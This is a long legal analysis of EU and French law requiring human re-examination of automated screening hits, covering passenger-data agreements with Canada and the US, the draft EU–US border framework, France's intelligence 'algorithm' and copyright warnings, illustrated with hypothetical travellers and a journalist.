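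Purpose also matters in immigration enforcement. In June 2025 federal health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A federal judge in California blocked the sharing for the states that had sued, then allowed it for basic details such as addresses from January 2026. If officials compare those addresses with immigration files to find people to deport, they are not checking anyone's right to benefits, so the Act's verification rule probably doesn't apply.

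## What data-transfer agreements require

When Ms Ferreira flies from Lisbon to Toronto, the airline sends her booking to Canada, where officials screen it under Canadian law. No passenger information unit in Europe checks any hit before a border officer sees it. A Portuguese judge could fill a gap in the PNR Directive by applying the EU's Charter, but a Canadian judge does not apply it. Whether Canada must re-examine a hit on her booking therefore depends on Canadian law and the wording of Canada's agreement with the EU.

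### Essential equivalence

As a rule, personal data may leave the EU only if the destination country protects it to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The Court of Justice set this standard in 2015 in *Schrems*, a case about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. EU legislation required only "adequate" protection. The Court held that another country may use different means from the EU, but they must work about as well in practice. Otherwise, it reasoned, anyone could get around the Charter by processing data abroad.

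Opinion 1/15 applied the same test to airline booking data. If a European authority must re-examine a hit before acting on it, a Canadian authority using data from Europe must do something equivalent.

There are exceptions, for example where a person explicitly consents to a transfer, but they are too narrow to cover every passenger on every flight. Governments mostly rely instead on a formal decision by the European Commission that a country's protection is adequate, or on a treaty with the EU that adds the missing safeguards. The Commission has made no adequacy decision for American police or border authorities, as Lund and Berthélémy point out in a July 2026 analysis for EDRi. The existing EU decision on the United States covers only transfers to private companies.

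A treaty also settles the data sender's legal position. Article 5 of the new *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) treats Canada's use of the data as adequate as long as Canada complies with the agreement. An airline that sends bookings under the agreement is deemed to have met the EU's rules on transfers. The airline therefore has no reason to ask how Canada reviews its hits, and nobody else checks the review process before each transfer.

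### Six clauses compared

The EU has put a clause on automated decisions in several agreements. Four cover passenger data: the 2012 agreements with the United States and Australia, part of the 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom, and the new agreement with Canada. The 2016 "Umbrella Agreement" protects data that the EU and the United States exchange for police work. The most recent text is a draft agreement with the United States on border security, the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), which Statewatch leaked.

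| Agreement | Harm that the clause covers | What the clause requires | Must criteria be specific and reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US passenger data, 2012 | Significant adverse action affecting legal interests | No solely automated decisions | No |
| EU–Australia passenger data, 2012 | Any adverse legal effect, or a significant effect | No solely automated decisions | No |
| EU–US police data, 2016 | Significant adverse action concerning relevant interests | No solely automated decisions, unless domestic law authorises them and the person can obtain human intervention | No |
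| EU–UK passenger data, 2020 | Significant adverse effect | No solely automated decisions | Yes |
| EU–Canada passenger data, 2025 | Significant adverse effect | No solely automated decisions | Yes |
| EU–US border security, April 2026 draft | Significant adverse action concerning relevant interests | No solely automated decisions, unless a party's legal framework authorises them and the person can obtain human intervention | No |

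Unlike the PNR Directive, none of the six clauses expressly requires a person to re-examine every hit. Four just bar solely automated decisions. The other two also bar them but let domestic law lift the ban, provided the person affected can obtain human intervention.

Small differences in wording can decide a case. A foreign tourist usually has no legal right to enter the United States, so officials could argue that turning one away affects no "legal interests" and falls outside the 2012 agreement. The phrase "relevant interests" in the two later American texts makes that argument harder. The Australian clause is the widest because it covers any adverse legal effect, however minor.

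The 2012 agreement with the United States also lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use bookings to select travellers for closer questioning on arrival. DHS could argue that an hour of questioning is not a significant adverse action, but the duty in Opinion 1/15 also covers minor measures.

The two 2012 agreements predate Opinion 1/15. The British and Canadian agreements came after it and include the Court's conditions for criteria and databases. But all four passenger data agreements keep the older wording on solely automated decisions, which also appears in the worldwide passenger data standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

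The EU has also negotiated passenger data agreements with Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, which are in the Schengen area but not the EU. In June 2025 the Commission proposed signing the agreement with Iceland (*Vorschlag für einen Beschluss des Rates über die Unterzeichnung*, 2025), and in November it proposed signing the one with Switzerland, under the same German title. Opinion 1/15 applies to these agreements too, because the EU may not conclude a treaty that is incompatible with the Charter.

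### Article 15 of the agreement with Canada

After the Court rejected the 2014 draft, the EU and Canada negotiated a new agreement and signed it in October 2024. Its preamble refers to Opinion 1/15, and the first two paragraphs of Article 15 follow the opinion closely.

Under the first paragraph, Canada must base automated processing on "non-discriminatory, specific and reliable pre-established models and criteria". The models and criteria must identify people who "might be under a reasonable suspicion" of involvement in terrorism or serious transnational crime. In exceptional cases, Canada may instead use them to protect someone's vital interests, for example during a serious public health emergency. The second paragraph limits the databases to those Canada uses for the purposes of the agreement and requires them to be reliable and up to date.

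The third paragraph is almost the same as in the rejected draft. Canada may not take decisions "significantly adversely affecting an individual" solely on the basis of automated processing, where the rejected draft had "a passenger". Neither version mentions re-examination, an individual check or non-automated means.

The Court had interpreted the old Article 15 as requiring re-examination, so it did not list re-examination among the necessary changes, and the negotiators could leave the sentence unchanged.

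Suppose a border officer in Toronto approves every hit, as Ms Duarte does in Lisbon, and Ms Ferreira spends three hours in an interview room. Canada could defend the officer by reading the third paragraph literally and arguing that a person took the decision and that it did not significantly affect Ms Ferreira. Neither defence would succeed under the Court's reading.

### Whether the Court's reading fills the gap

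There is a good argument that the third paragraph means what the Court said it meant. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the words of a treaty take their ordinary meaning in context, and the preamble is part of that context. Canada signed a text that refers to Opinion 1/15 and kept a sentence that the Court had interpreted in that opinion. The two sides had reopened negotiations because of the opinion, so they had good reason to change the sentence if they wanted it to mean something else.

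Canada could answer that the ordinary meaning of "solely" is clear. The preamble also cites the ICAO standards, which use the same wording for countries unfamiliar with the Court's reading. Because the new text spells out the Court's requirements on criteria and databases, a reader could conclude that the drafters left out re-examination deliberately.

The history of the text makes the first reading more convincing, but this may not help Ms Ferreira much. The agreement gives her access to judicial redress "in accordance with Canadian law", and in Canada a treaty does not change domestic law until legislation implements it. A judge there could take account of Opinion 1/15 but would not have to follow it. If the EU and Canada disagree about Article 15, they must settle it through diplomatic channels. If that fails, either side can suspend the agreement with 120 days' notice, but the EU is unlikely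 to do so over one badly reviewed hit.

If the Court of Justice learned that Canadian officers acted on hits without checking them, it could still find that the EU should not have concluded the agreement or should stop applying it. That would protect later passengers by stopping the transfers, but it would not oblige Canadian officers to check hits.

Other articles of the agreement provide some of the same protection. Article 19 allows the Canadian authority that receives the bookings to disclose them to other Canadian authorities only case by case, and only when the particular circumstances require it. If the police want Ms Ferreira's data, someone should have to look at her case first. But if the authority that runs the screening also stops her at the airport, it discloses nothing, so Article 19 doesn't apply. Article 17 requires a court or an independent body to review some later uses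 of stored data in advance, but it excludes border checks.

Ms Ferreira could ask for a copy of her booking data under Article 12, but the copy might not show that the booking had produced a hit. Canada has to notify passengers individually when it discloses their data or uses their stored data for something other than border checks, but it does not have to when an officer only questions someone on arrival.

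The most useful provision may be the joint review, which starts one year after the agreement takes effect. The reviewers must examine whether the models, criteria and databases are reliable, relevant and up to date, "taking into account statistical data". The agreement leaves out international research, which the Court had also wanted them to consider, and doesn't list re-examination as a topic. But Canada must log and document all its processing, and must give the reviewers access to documents, statistics, systems and staff on request. The Commission's team could therefore ask how many hits the officers rejected and read a sample of the files, which would reveal more about the human check than the wording of Article 15 does.

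The negotiators could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence that copied the requirement of individual review by non-automated means from Article 6(5) of the PNR Directive. The EU had adopted that directive eight years before they signed.

The agreement takes effect once each side has told the other that its internal procedures are complete. The European Parliament consented on 12 March 2025 and the Council concluded the agreement on 14 April, after which Canada still had to ratify it (Wahl, 2025, *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*). In April 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the agreement as either not in force or awaiting notification. Once it takes effect, Canada must apply it to all the booking data it already holds. The agreement will then renew every seven years unless one side gives notice that it does not want to renew.

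### A query from Boston

The United States announced in February 2022 that countries in its Visa Waiver Program, which lets their citizens visit without a visa, would have to conclude an "Enhanced Border Security Partnership". According to a note from the Council of the EU, these partnerships would give the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) access to national biometric records, such as fingerprints, for immigration screening. DHS expects the partnerships to be working by 31 December 2026 and will then assess whether each country still qualifies for the programme.

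In *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640* of 16 December 2025, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate a framework agreement with the United States that sets common rules. The framework does not itself permit any transfers. Each country must conclude its own agreement with the United States, and that agreement must name the national databases involved. The April draft excludes Denmark and would cover Ireland only if the EU notified the United States that Ireland was included.

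Suppose Ms Ferreira lands in Boston and an American computer flags her. Under the draft, officers there may send an automated query to Portugal if there is "reason to believe" that she could pose a genuine risk to public security or public order. That reason can come from a risk assessment or a pattern, so a hit on one computer can be enough to start a search on another. She must also have a link with Portugal, such as citizenship or an earlier stay there.

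The query may contain her name and date of birth, her fingerprints, or both. Portugal's system has to respond in near real time. If it finds a match, it automatically returns a confirmation, with a photograph and identifying details if available.

The Portuguese authority must then immediately assess whether the match relates to a security risk and send any "indications of risk" to Boston. At the border, it must do this in near real time too. These duties apply only as far as Portugal's own agreement with the United States provides for them, but Portugal may find it difficult to refuse.

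The draft first mentions a human assessment in Article 9, which covers requests for further information after a match. Even there, the official only has to check whether the conditions for sending the information are met, not whether the match concerns the right person. By contrast, the PNR Directive requires a person to review a match before the passenger information unit passes it on.

Lund and Berthélémy conclude that meaningful human review would be impossible for queries from the border, because the answer has to arrive so quickly. That may be too strong, since the draft doesn't define "near real time" and an officer on duty could compare two dates of birth in a minute or so. But the officer could not study a police file in that time, find out who made an allegation or ask whether it was still current. A quick check would catch some mistaken identities but miss most outdated or unreliable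 records.

They also object that the automatic answer contains more than a yes or no. When police forces in two EU countries search each other's databases, the first answer only confirms that there is a match, and personal details follow later. Sending less data would protect people's privacy, but the photograph would let an officer in Boston see that Portugal's record concerns a different woman. The June draft allowed a photograph to be sent only if it was necessary, which it usually would be for a match based only on a common name.

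Two automated results can also look like independent evidence when they are not. Suppose the first American hit leaves the odds at 175 to 1 against Ms Ferreira being a wanted person, as in the example with the Canadian figures. An independent match that was 100 times as likely for a wanted person as for anyone else would reduce those odds to less than 2 to 1 against. But if both databases contain an alert about the same wanted woman, and both matched it on the same name, the second match only repeats the first mistake and the odds remain 175 to 1 against. An officer who doesn't know what each computer compared can't tell whether the second match is independent.

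### The automated-decision clause, draft by draft

An entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States* (2026) dates the first draft of the agreement to 10 February. The news site Euractiv obtained the draft that month. According to heise online's *US algorithms as border guards*, the draft prohibited decisions with significant negative consequences made by an algorithm alone, unless US law authorised them. Where US law did authorise them, the draft required "appropriate safeguards", such as a right to ask for human intervention.

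The Commission described the April draft as an agreement in principle between the lead negotiators. Article 21 of the draft prohibits significant adverse decisions based solely on automated processing "unless authorised under the Parties' respective legal frameworks". The safeguards must include "the possibility to obtain human intervention".

Article 21 takes this exception almost word for word from the Umbrella Agreement, which the EU accepted in 2016. One of the few changes may be important. The older text required "domestic law" to authorise the decision, while the new one refers to a "legal framework". DHS could argue that this also covers an executive order or the department's own regulations, which it can change much more easily than an act of Congress.

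The June draft appears to have left the clause unchanged. Statewatch's *Leaked* (2026) found only one change in the data-protection section, where a yearly review of how long data is kept replaced a "periodic" one. Elsewhere, the draft required a "serious and genuine" risk before data could be exchanged. According to notes in the draft, the United States "strongly insists" on no further limits. The Austrian Parliament's *Third revised draft Framework Agreement* (2026) records a third revision in early July.

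The Commission published its final text on 10 September. Euractiv's *Données des voyageurs* (2026) reported that an earlier version had not completely ruled out fully automated decisions, but did not report whether the final version rules them out. If the clause kept its April wording, it offers less protection than any of the EU's passenger data agreements, none of which lets domestic law lift the ban on such decisions.

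If it did, and American rules authorised a computer to cancel travel permits, the computer could cancel Ms Ferreira's permit because of a false match. She would then have to ask for a person to review the cancellation, and the draft sets no deadline for that person's decision. The draft also lets governments inform travellers through a general public notice, so she might never learn that the cancellation was automated or that Portugal had supplied the match.

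### The Commission's case and the objections

The Commission argues that the agreement contains "clear and robust" data protection safeguards, which every national agreement with the United States will have to respect. It also considers the text consistent with EU law and the Charter, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026).

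The April draft shows why common rules could be useful. The United States would have to work with the EU countries it already has partnerships with to bring those partnerships into line with the framework. Without common rules, each government would negotiate its own safeguards, with visa-free travel for its citizens at stake.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) made a similar point before the negotiations began. In an opinion of 17 September 2025, it generally supported a common framework with safeguards at EU level, as eucrim's *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes* reports. It also warned that the agreement would set an important precedent because it would be the first by the EU to share personal data, including fingerprints, on a large scale for another country's border and immigration control, so the exchange had to remain strictly necessary and proportionate.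 The opinion came almost five months before the first draft, so it can't be read as approval of Article 21.

Lund and Berthélémy think that Article 21 probably breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and the right to an effective judicial remedy. Both EU laws also let legislation authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, so the first two claims need some qualification. But the two laws require EU or national legislation, which courts in Europe can test against the Charter, while Article 21 would accept American rules that no European court can strike down.

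The argument from Opinion 1/15 is stronger. If the Charter requires a person to re-examine hits from airline bookings before Canada acts on them, it is hard to see why it would require less for matches from police records and fingerprints. The United States could reply that the opinion concerned the screening of every passenger, whereas these queries concern selected travellers. But the margin of error that led the Court to require re-examination remains even when a computer has made a first selection.

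The right to ask for human intervention also depends on remedies in the United States, which Lund and Berthélémy find weak. The Judicial Redress Act, which gives EU citizens some rights over their data in American courts, covers only data sent for criminal law enforcement, not data sent for border screening. Someone who sues must also show a concrete injury, which is difficult if nobody has told them about the match. The draft leaves remedies to each side's own law, and under its preamble, not every type of remedy has to be available in every case.

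Under Article 4(3), processing that follows the agreement's safeguards is "deemed to comply" with each side's rules on international transfers. Lund and Berthélémy conclude that EU countries could not refuse a transfer on data protection grounds. Article 11 allows refusal if an answer would conflict with domestic law or international obligations, but an automatic system that answers within seconds would rarely leave time for anyone to refuse.

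They also compare the draft with the Commission's instructions. EU governments had wanted to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, with no exception for American law. The adopted instructions are not public, so the comparison relies on the Commission's proposed version, leaked Council papers and press reports.

A joint committee would monitor the agreement using statistics on the number of queries, the share that produced a match and the speed of the answers. The list omits the number of matches that concerned the wrong person. It is not exhaustive, so the committee could ask for that figure, but it works by consensus, so both sides would have to agree. Neither side could take a dispute to a court or tribunal.

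### The state of adoption

The Council has to decide whether to sign the agreement, and the European Parliament then has to consent before the Council can conclude it. According to Euractiv, the Council had already sent the Commission back to negotiate once, and some governments still had "significant concerns" (translated) afterwards. Left-wing and centrist members of Parliament called the American threat to withdraw visa-free travel an unacceptable attack on Europeans' sovereignty and privacy.

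The April draft would let both sides apply the agreement provisionally from the day they sign it, so it could operate before Parliament votes. Even then, data could flow under it only where a country also had its own agreement with the United States. Those agreements could supply some of what the framework lacks. Portugal, for example, could require one of its officers to confirm each match before any indication of risk goes to Boston, if the United States accepted the delay.

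## Automated analysis of traffic and location data

French intelligence services can have a computer search the country's phone and internet traffic for patterns that might reveal a threat. Officials call this "the algorithm". Parliament created it in 2015 through Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code, at first only to prevent terrorism. Privacy groups challenged it, and in October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that the duty to re-examine hits applies to communications data as well as airline bookings.

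### A hit without a name

An intelligence service that wants to use an algorithm proposes parameters, which describe the connections that should produce a hit. The CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees surveillance techniques, gives an opinion on the parameters, and the Prime Minister decides. Under the version of the law the Court examined, phone and internet companies then ran the parameters over all their users' data. The program could use traffic and location data but not the content of calls or messages, and it reported only the connections that matched the parameters.

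The report does not name the person flagged. To identify them, the service has to apply again. After a second opinion from the commission, the Prime Minister can authorise officials to identify the person and collect data about them. The officials have 60 days to use this data and must then destroy it, unless serious evidence confirms the threat.

The real parameters are secret, so the rule in this example is invented. The commission's president, Vincent Mazauric, told deputies at a closed hearing in September 2025 that the parameters concern behaviour but that he could not describe them more precisely, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 94* (2025). Suppose the program flags any handset that connects to an extremist forum several nights a week and then switches to a new SIM card. Camille Roche, a journalist in Marseille, is writing about the forum and changes her SIM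 card before a reporting trip. The service receives a device number and the connections that fitted the rule, but nothing to show that the device belongs to a journalist.

### Why nameless screening is still a serious interference

The CJEU found that the data is personal data from the start, even if the program analyses it without identifying users. Officials can identify a flagged user later, so everyone whose data is analysed remains identifiable (paragraph 171). The court therefore gave little weight to an argument a government could make, that analysis does little harm when the program doesn't identify users.

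In paragraph 172, the Court described the analysis as general and indiscriminate processing that companies carry out for the state. It covers all traffic and location data of all users, and the Court treated it as separate from any later collection of data about the people it picks out. The analysis therefore also affects Ms Roche's neighbour, whose data never produces a hit.

Earlier rulings, which *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* traces back to the *Digital Rights Ireland* case of 2014, mostly concerned how long companies must store such records and who may consult them. Here the Court had to assess a program that reads all of them. It found that the French law departed from the confidentiality of communications guaranteed by the EU's ePrivacy Directive and interfered with the rights to private life, data protection and freedom of expression. Freedom of expression was not at issue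 in Opinion 1/15. People who know that a computer is checking their connections may avoid reading about extremism.

The CJEU called the interference "particularly serious" because the data can reveal what kind of information someone looks up online, and because the program checks people whose conduct has no link, even an indirect or remote one, with terrorism.

Mazauric rejected the description of the algorithm as mass surveillance. He said it compares a defined group of people, not the whole population, with certain kinds of behaviour, and produces only an anonymous signal. Both descriptions can fit the same program. The parameters may well describe a small group, but the program can only find its members by also checking the data of people outside it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about number plates in 2018.

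### When a state may use the technique

The Court allows automated analysis of traffic and location data under the conditions in paragraphs 177 to 181. The state must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and it may analyse everyone's data only for a strictly limited period. In France the first authorisation for an algorithm lasts two months, but the Prime Minister can renew it. The judgment doesn't cap the number of renewals, so an exceptional measure can continue for years if the threat persists.

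A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the government respects the safeguards.

As in Opinion 1/15, the parameters must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. They may not rest on religion, political opinion, ethnic origin, health or similar characteristics "in isolation", which leaves some room to use these characteristics alongside other criteria. The PNR Directive, by contrast, bans them altogether as criteria for screening airline bookings. Under the Court's wording, a rule that flagged everyone who visited a mosque's website would clearly fail, but one that combined such visits with calls to a known recruiter might pass, even though religion would still affect who was flagged.

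### Surveillance as an adverse measure

In paragraph 182, the Court repeats the duty from Opinion 1/15 to re-examine hits, but it gives a new example of an adverse measure, the later real-time collection of the person's traffic and location data.

This matters because intelligence services often never confront the people they watch. If only an arrest or a search counted as adverse, a service could track Ms Roche's phone for months based on one unchecked hit. It would have to re-examine the hit only if it decided to arrest or search her, and if it lost interest in her, nobody would ever do so.

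She would suffer harm in the meantime, since real-time location data would show where she sleeps, which doctor she sees and which sources she meets. Collecting this data would also make a mistake harder to correct, because months of data on an innocent person contain many coincidences that an analyst may find suspicious.

It is less clear whether identifying her is also an adverse measure. Her profession would clear her, but the analyst who re-examines the hit has only nameless data. If identifying her is part of the re-examination, the analyst can find out who she is and close the file. But if it is an adverse measure, the analyst must first find other support for the hit in the nameless data.

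French law makes the second problem hard to avoid, because the same provision covers both identifying a person and collecting data about them. A service that asks for both at once has to re-examine the hit before applying, when it has very little information. It would be better to ask first for only the name, check who the person is, and then decide whether to apply for more. The analyst would learn the identity of some innocent people, but would collect less data about them.

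Ms Roche's profession also gives her legal protection, but the program can't apply it, and it can't take effect while the service knows her only by a device number. French law prohibits placing journalists, lawyers, judges and members of parliament under surveillance because of their work, and the full commission must examine any request that concerns them.

### Re-examination, prior review and notification

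The judgment contains several duties that apply at different times and to different people:

| Duty | Who carries it out | When | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the algorithm (paragraph 179) | A court or independent body, with a binding decision | No fixed time | Whether the threat exists and the safeguards are respected |
| Re-examination of a hit (182) | A person | Before any adverse measure | Whether the hit justifies action against this individual |
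| Prior review of real-time collection (189) | A court or independent body, with a binding decision | Before collection, or soon after in urgent cases | Whether collection is strictly necessary |
| Notification (191) | The authority | Once it no longer endangers the authority's work | Nothing, but it allows the person to go to court |

The Court did not require the person who re-examines a hit to be independent, so an analyst in the intelligence service can do it. The reviewer under paragraph 189 must be independent, but may see only the file the service has prepared. A judge who reads that a device "shows behaviour consistent with radicalisation" can decide whether this would justify tracking without knowing that the behaviour was visiting a forum and buying a SIM card. If nobody has examined the hit properly, the independent review can easily miss a mistake in it.

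In urgent cases, the CJEU allows the independent review of real-time collection to take place shortly afterwards, but paragraph 182 contains no such exception for human re-examination. A service that fears an imminent attack may therefore start tracking a phone before a judge has approved it, provided that a person has already re-examined the hit.

Real-time collection also has to meet a higher standard than a hit does. Under paragraph 188, the authorities need a valid reason to suspect that the person is involved in terrorism in some way. A match with the program's parameters can't be enough, because the program would then be making the decision that the Court reserved for people.

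Notification also depends on how far a case goes. The authority only has to publish general information about the screening itself. It must notify a person individually if the data fits the parameters and it identifies that person in order to analyse their data in greater depth. No individual notice is therefore required when an analyst dismisses a hit without identifying the person. But if the service identifies Ms Roche and then clears her, the judgment requires it to tell her once doing so no longer jeopardises its work. That would give her a chance to learn of the error, which an airline passenger usually doesn't get when a unit dismisses a hit.

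France has no general duty of this kind. Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the commission and then to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The commission answers that it has made the necessary checks, without confirming or denying any surveillance. The procedure may correct an illegal measure, but only for someone who already suspects surveillance.

### What France changed

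The Council of State applied the judgment in *French Data Network* in April 2021. It accepted that France faced a threat serious enough to justify the technique, but found fault with the prior review because the Prime Minister was free to ignore the commission's opinions.

Parliament responded three months later with *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021). The commission's opinions still don't bind the Prime Minister, but if a Prime Minister overrides a negative one, the commission immediately refers the case to the Council of State, which has 24 hours to decide. Mazauric told the deputies that this procedure had been enough of a deterrent that it had never been used.

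A court now makes the final decision in disputed cases, which comes close to the binding decision that the Court of Justice wanted. The arrangement is weaker if the commission approves a poor request, because the case does not then go to a judge automatically.

The 2021 law also expanded the technique, which until then had been an experiment that parliament kept extending. The government's impact study, published by the Assemblée nationale, covers proposals to make the algorithm permanent, change how it was run and let it analyse full web addresses. The Groupement interministériel de contrôle, a service under the Prime Minister, now runs the parameters, which the phone and internet companies used to do.

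This change of operator could have put the analysis outside the Court of Justice's jurisdiction, which depended on French law obliging companies to process their customers' data. The ePrivacy Directive doesn't apply if a state intercepts communications without imposing any duty on the companies. But the companies still have to make the data from their networks available, so the Court's conditions should continue to apply.

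Full web addresses caused more controversy. The name of a website shows which newspaper someone reads, while the full address of a page can show that they read an article about abortion. It may even contain the words they typed into a search engine. In 2025 left-wing deputies tried to remove these addresses from the algorithm, arguing in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that they are "mixed" data, which also reveal content. A full address might show the analyst at once that Ms Roche was reading the forum's archive and not its chat rooms, but the program would have to examine everyone's reading to provide that detail.

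A law of July 2024 extended the algorithm, on a trial basis, beyond terrorism to foreign interference and threats to national defence. The annual report of parliament's intelligence delegation, published by the Sénat, describes 2024 as marked by the Paris Olympics and the fight against foreign interference. These new purposes can fall within national security as the Court of Justice understands it, but the parameters may be harder to write because someone who talks regularly to foreign officials might be a spy, a business executive or a researcher.

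### The failed extension to organised crime

In spring 2025 parliament voted to use the algorithm against organised crime as well, in Article 15 of a bill on drug trafficking. La Quadrature du Net objected to the bill's surveillance measures in a submission to the Constitutional Council (Levain, *Contribution extérieure*, 2025). On 12 June the Council struck down Article 15. The bill became law the next day without that article and a few other provisions (Journal officiel, *Loi no 2025-532 du 13 juin 2025*, 2025).

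According to Mazauric, the Council recognised a public interest in the extension itself. But it found that the law did not regulate the use of web addresses closely enough to be proportionate. Parliament had added web addresses in 2021, and nobody had referred that change to the Council at the time. The services had not yet used them in an algorithm, which Mazauric thought had influenced the judges. In *Loi Narcotrafic*, Amirshahi and Regol (2025), two deputies who opposed parts of the law, welcomed the decision as the end of large-scale algorithmic processing of web addresses. The decision dealt less with whether algorithms may look for drug traffickers.

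Mazauric concluded that parliament could return to the subject. The commission supports an extension because, since its 2023 report, it has regarded organised crime as a threat to France's institutions and not just as banditry.

EU law may be the larger obstacle. *La Quadrature du Net* reserves this kind of analysis for threats to national security, which the Court defines as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. In a 2022 case about Irish phone records, the Court refused to treat even particularly serious crime as equivalent to such a threat. The commission's description of organised crime fits the definition better than an ordinary drug case would, and gangs that bribe port officials and threaten judges endanger institutions. But an algorithm aimed at every large drug network would reach well beyond those gangs. Human re-examination of each hit would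 not solve this, because it is required in addition to a national security threat.

Pressure to use data about communications is likely to grow as their content becomes harder to read. In May 2026 the intelligence delegation called encryption a major obstacle for the courts and the intelligence services, and quoted the commission's finding that telephone tapping had become much less productive (Sénat, 2026). Encryption hides what Ms Roche writes to a source, but it often doesn't hide when she connects or where she connects from.

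The services are also gaining access to other kinds of location data. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) reported in July that the French interior ministry had used the RIPOST bill to strengthen access to number-plate readers, in effect creating a new intelligence technique. When the state operates the cameras itself, no phone or internet company is involved, so the re-examination rule in *La Quadrature du Net* would probably not apply. A similar duty would then have to come from French law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

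### Whether French law contains the duty

Article L. 851-3 does not require anyone to re-examine a hit individually and by non-automated means, but its procedure achieves part of the same result. An officer has to apply for the person's name and give reasons, the commission has to give an opinion, and the Prime Minister or a delegate has to sign. If the service then wants to intercept calls or enter a computer, it needs a further authorisation.

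These steps require a person, but that person can complete them without checking the hit. An officer might write only that a device met the parameters of a certain algorithm, which would just repeat the computer's result. To satisfy paragraph 182, the officer would have to explain which connections produced the hit, what innocent explanations they considered and why suspicion remained.

France's 1978 data protection act prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects, but the service can argue that secretly collecting someone's data doesn't change their legal position.

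The commission could refuse a request that contained no human reasoning, but whether it would notice one depends partly on staffing. It has 14 case officers and handles about 100,000 requests a year across all techniques, or roughly 7,000 per officer and more than 30 per officer each working day. It usually handles requests within 24 to 72 hours. The officers also help carry out 120 to 130 inspections a year. Many requests are probably routine, and those about algorithms may receive more attention, but Mazauric warned that the commission would soon reach the limit of its capacity if nothing changed.

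Better tools may help inspectors. Mazauric said that they had been able for several months to use a search tool that one of the services uses daily. In June 2026, when the commission presented its latest activity report, Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026) reported that the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, had given the commission a tool for overseeing the surveillance of international communications. With such access, an inspector could compare a hit with the request that followed it and see whether an analyst had added anything.

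By September 2025 the Prime Minister had authorised only six algorithms, and five of them were running. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) put the number in service at six in June 2026, when the government sent parliament a report on their use against terrorism.

Other numbers from the hearing suggest an upper limit on how many people the algorithms flag, which these figures don't show. The commission estimates that the services monitored 24,308 people in 2024, by all techniques combined, with a margin of 10%. An algorithm that screened 60 million users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the rate assumed in the Canadian example, would produce 60,000 false hits, more than twice the number of people monitored. Either the real error rate is far lower, or analysts dismiss most hits before they ask for a name.

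Mazauric's account partly supports the first explanation. The commission rejects parameters that are too broad and also questions ones that are too narrow. Mazauric asked whether an algorithm would be worth having if it produced only one report every six months. But that question is about usefulness, and even a small number of hits can all be false. If an algorithm is used to find three people in a population of 60 million and produces ten hits, at least seven are wrong.

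The law requires the services to review an algorithm's overall results when they ask to renew it. They must state how many identifiers it flagged and analyse how relevant the hits were. This review resembles the regular checks of parameters and databases that paragraph 182 also requires. It could reveal that an algorithm mostly flags journalists, but only after analysts had learned who those people were.

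French law therefore leaves re-examination largely to practice. The procedure makes it likely that somebody will think about a hit before the service acts on it, which is more than a ban on solely automated decisions would achieve alone. Parliament could close the remaining gap by adding one sentence requiring the officer to record an individual assessment before applying for a name. Until then, a court could read the Court of Justice's requirement into the existing procedure, but Ms Roche would first have to find out or guess that she had been flagged.

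### Copyright warnings and automated review

La Quadrature du Net and other groups later challenged a much milder French system, which sends warnings to people whose internet connections are used for illegal file sharing. The Court of Justice decided the case, C-470/21, in April 2024 (EUR-Lex (2024)).

Organisations that represent film and music companies collect the internet (IP) addresses of people who share protected works and pass the addresses to a public authority, Hadopi, which became part of the media regulator Arcom in 2022. The authority asks internet providers for the names of the subscribers. It sends a first warning by email and a second by registered letter if the subscriber's connection is used to share protected works again. If it happens a third time, the authority may refer the case to a prosecutor. Much of this work is automated because of its scale.

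The Court accepted that the authority may obtain names without a court's prior approval, on strict conditions. Providers must store the different kinds of data separately, so that nobody can combine them into a profile of a customer's life. The authority may use the names only to identify suspects.

When the authority reaches the third stage and wants to link a person's identity with the titles of the works again, a court or an independent body must first review the case and approve the link. One film title reveals little, but several may suggest someone's sexual orientation or political views. The review "cannot be entirely automated".

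In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court required a person to check a program's output, whereas in the copyright case the question was whether the independent check could itself be done by a program, perhaps one that approved every request with the correct data. The Court ruled this out because the reviewer has to balance the investigation against the subscriber's privacy. Together, the two rulings prevent a government from replacing a human check with another program.

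The judgment also allows more automation where less is at stake, so a person doesn't have to re-examine every case before the first warning email. A subscriber can ignore a mistaken warning, though it is unpleasant, but can't ignore a referral to a prosecutor. However, warnings accumulate. If a subscriber has already received two that nobody checked, the third case may look much stronger than it is, so the reviewer should also examine the evidence for the first two.

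Finally, a body independent of the authority must regularly check the authority's data processing system, including how reliably it detects possible infringements. The Court had required similar checks of models in Opinion 1/15, but left them to a joint review by the EU and Canada. An independent body is less likely to overlook an error rate that would embarrass the authority.

### Human confirmation when companies scan messages

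Some companies scan their users' messages for child sexual abuse. This goes further than the French algorithm because the programs read content. The companies also do it voluntarily rather than on a government's orders. They need an exemption from the ePrivacy Directive to do so. The EU first granted one in 2021, through Regulation 2021/1232, and extended it once before it expired in April 2026.

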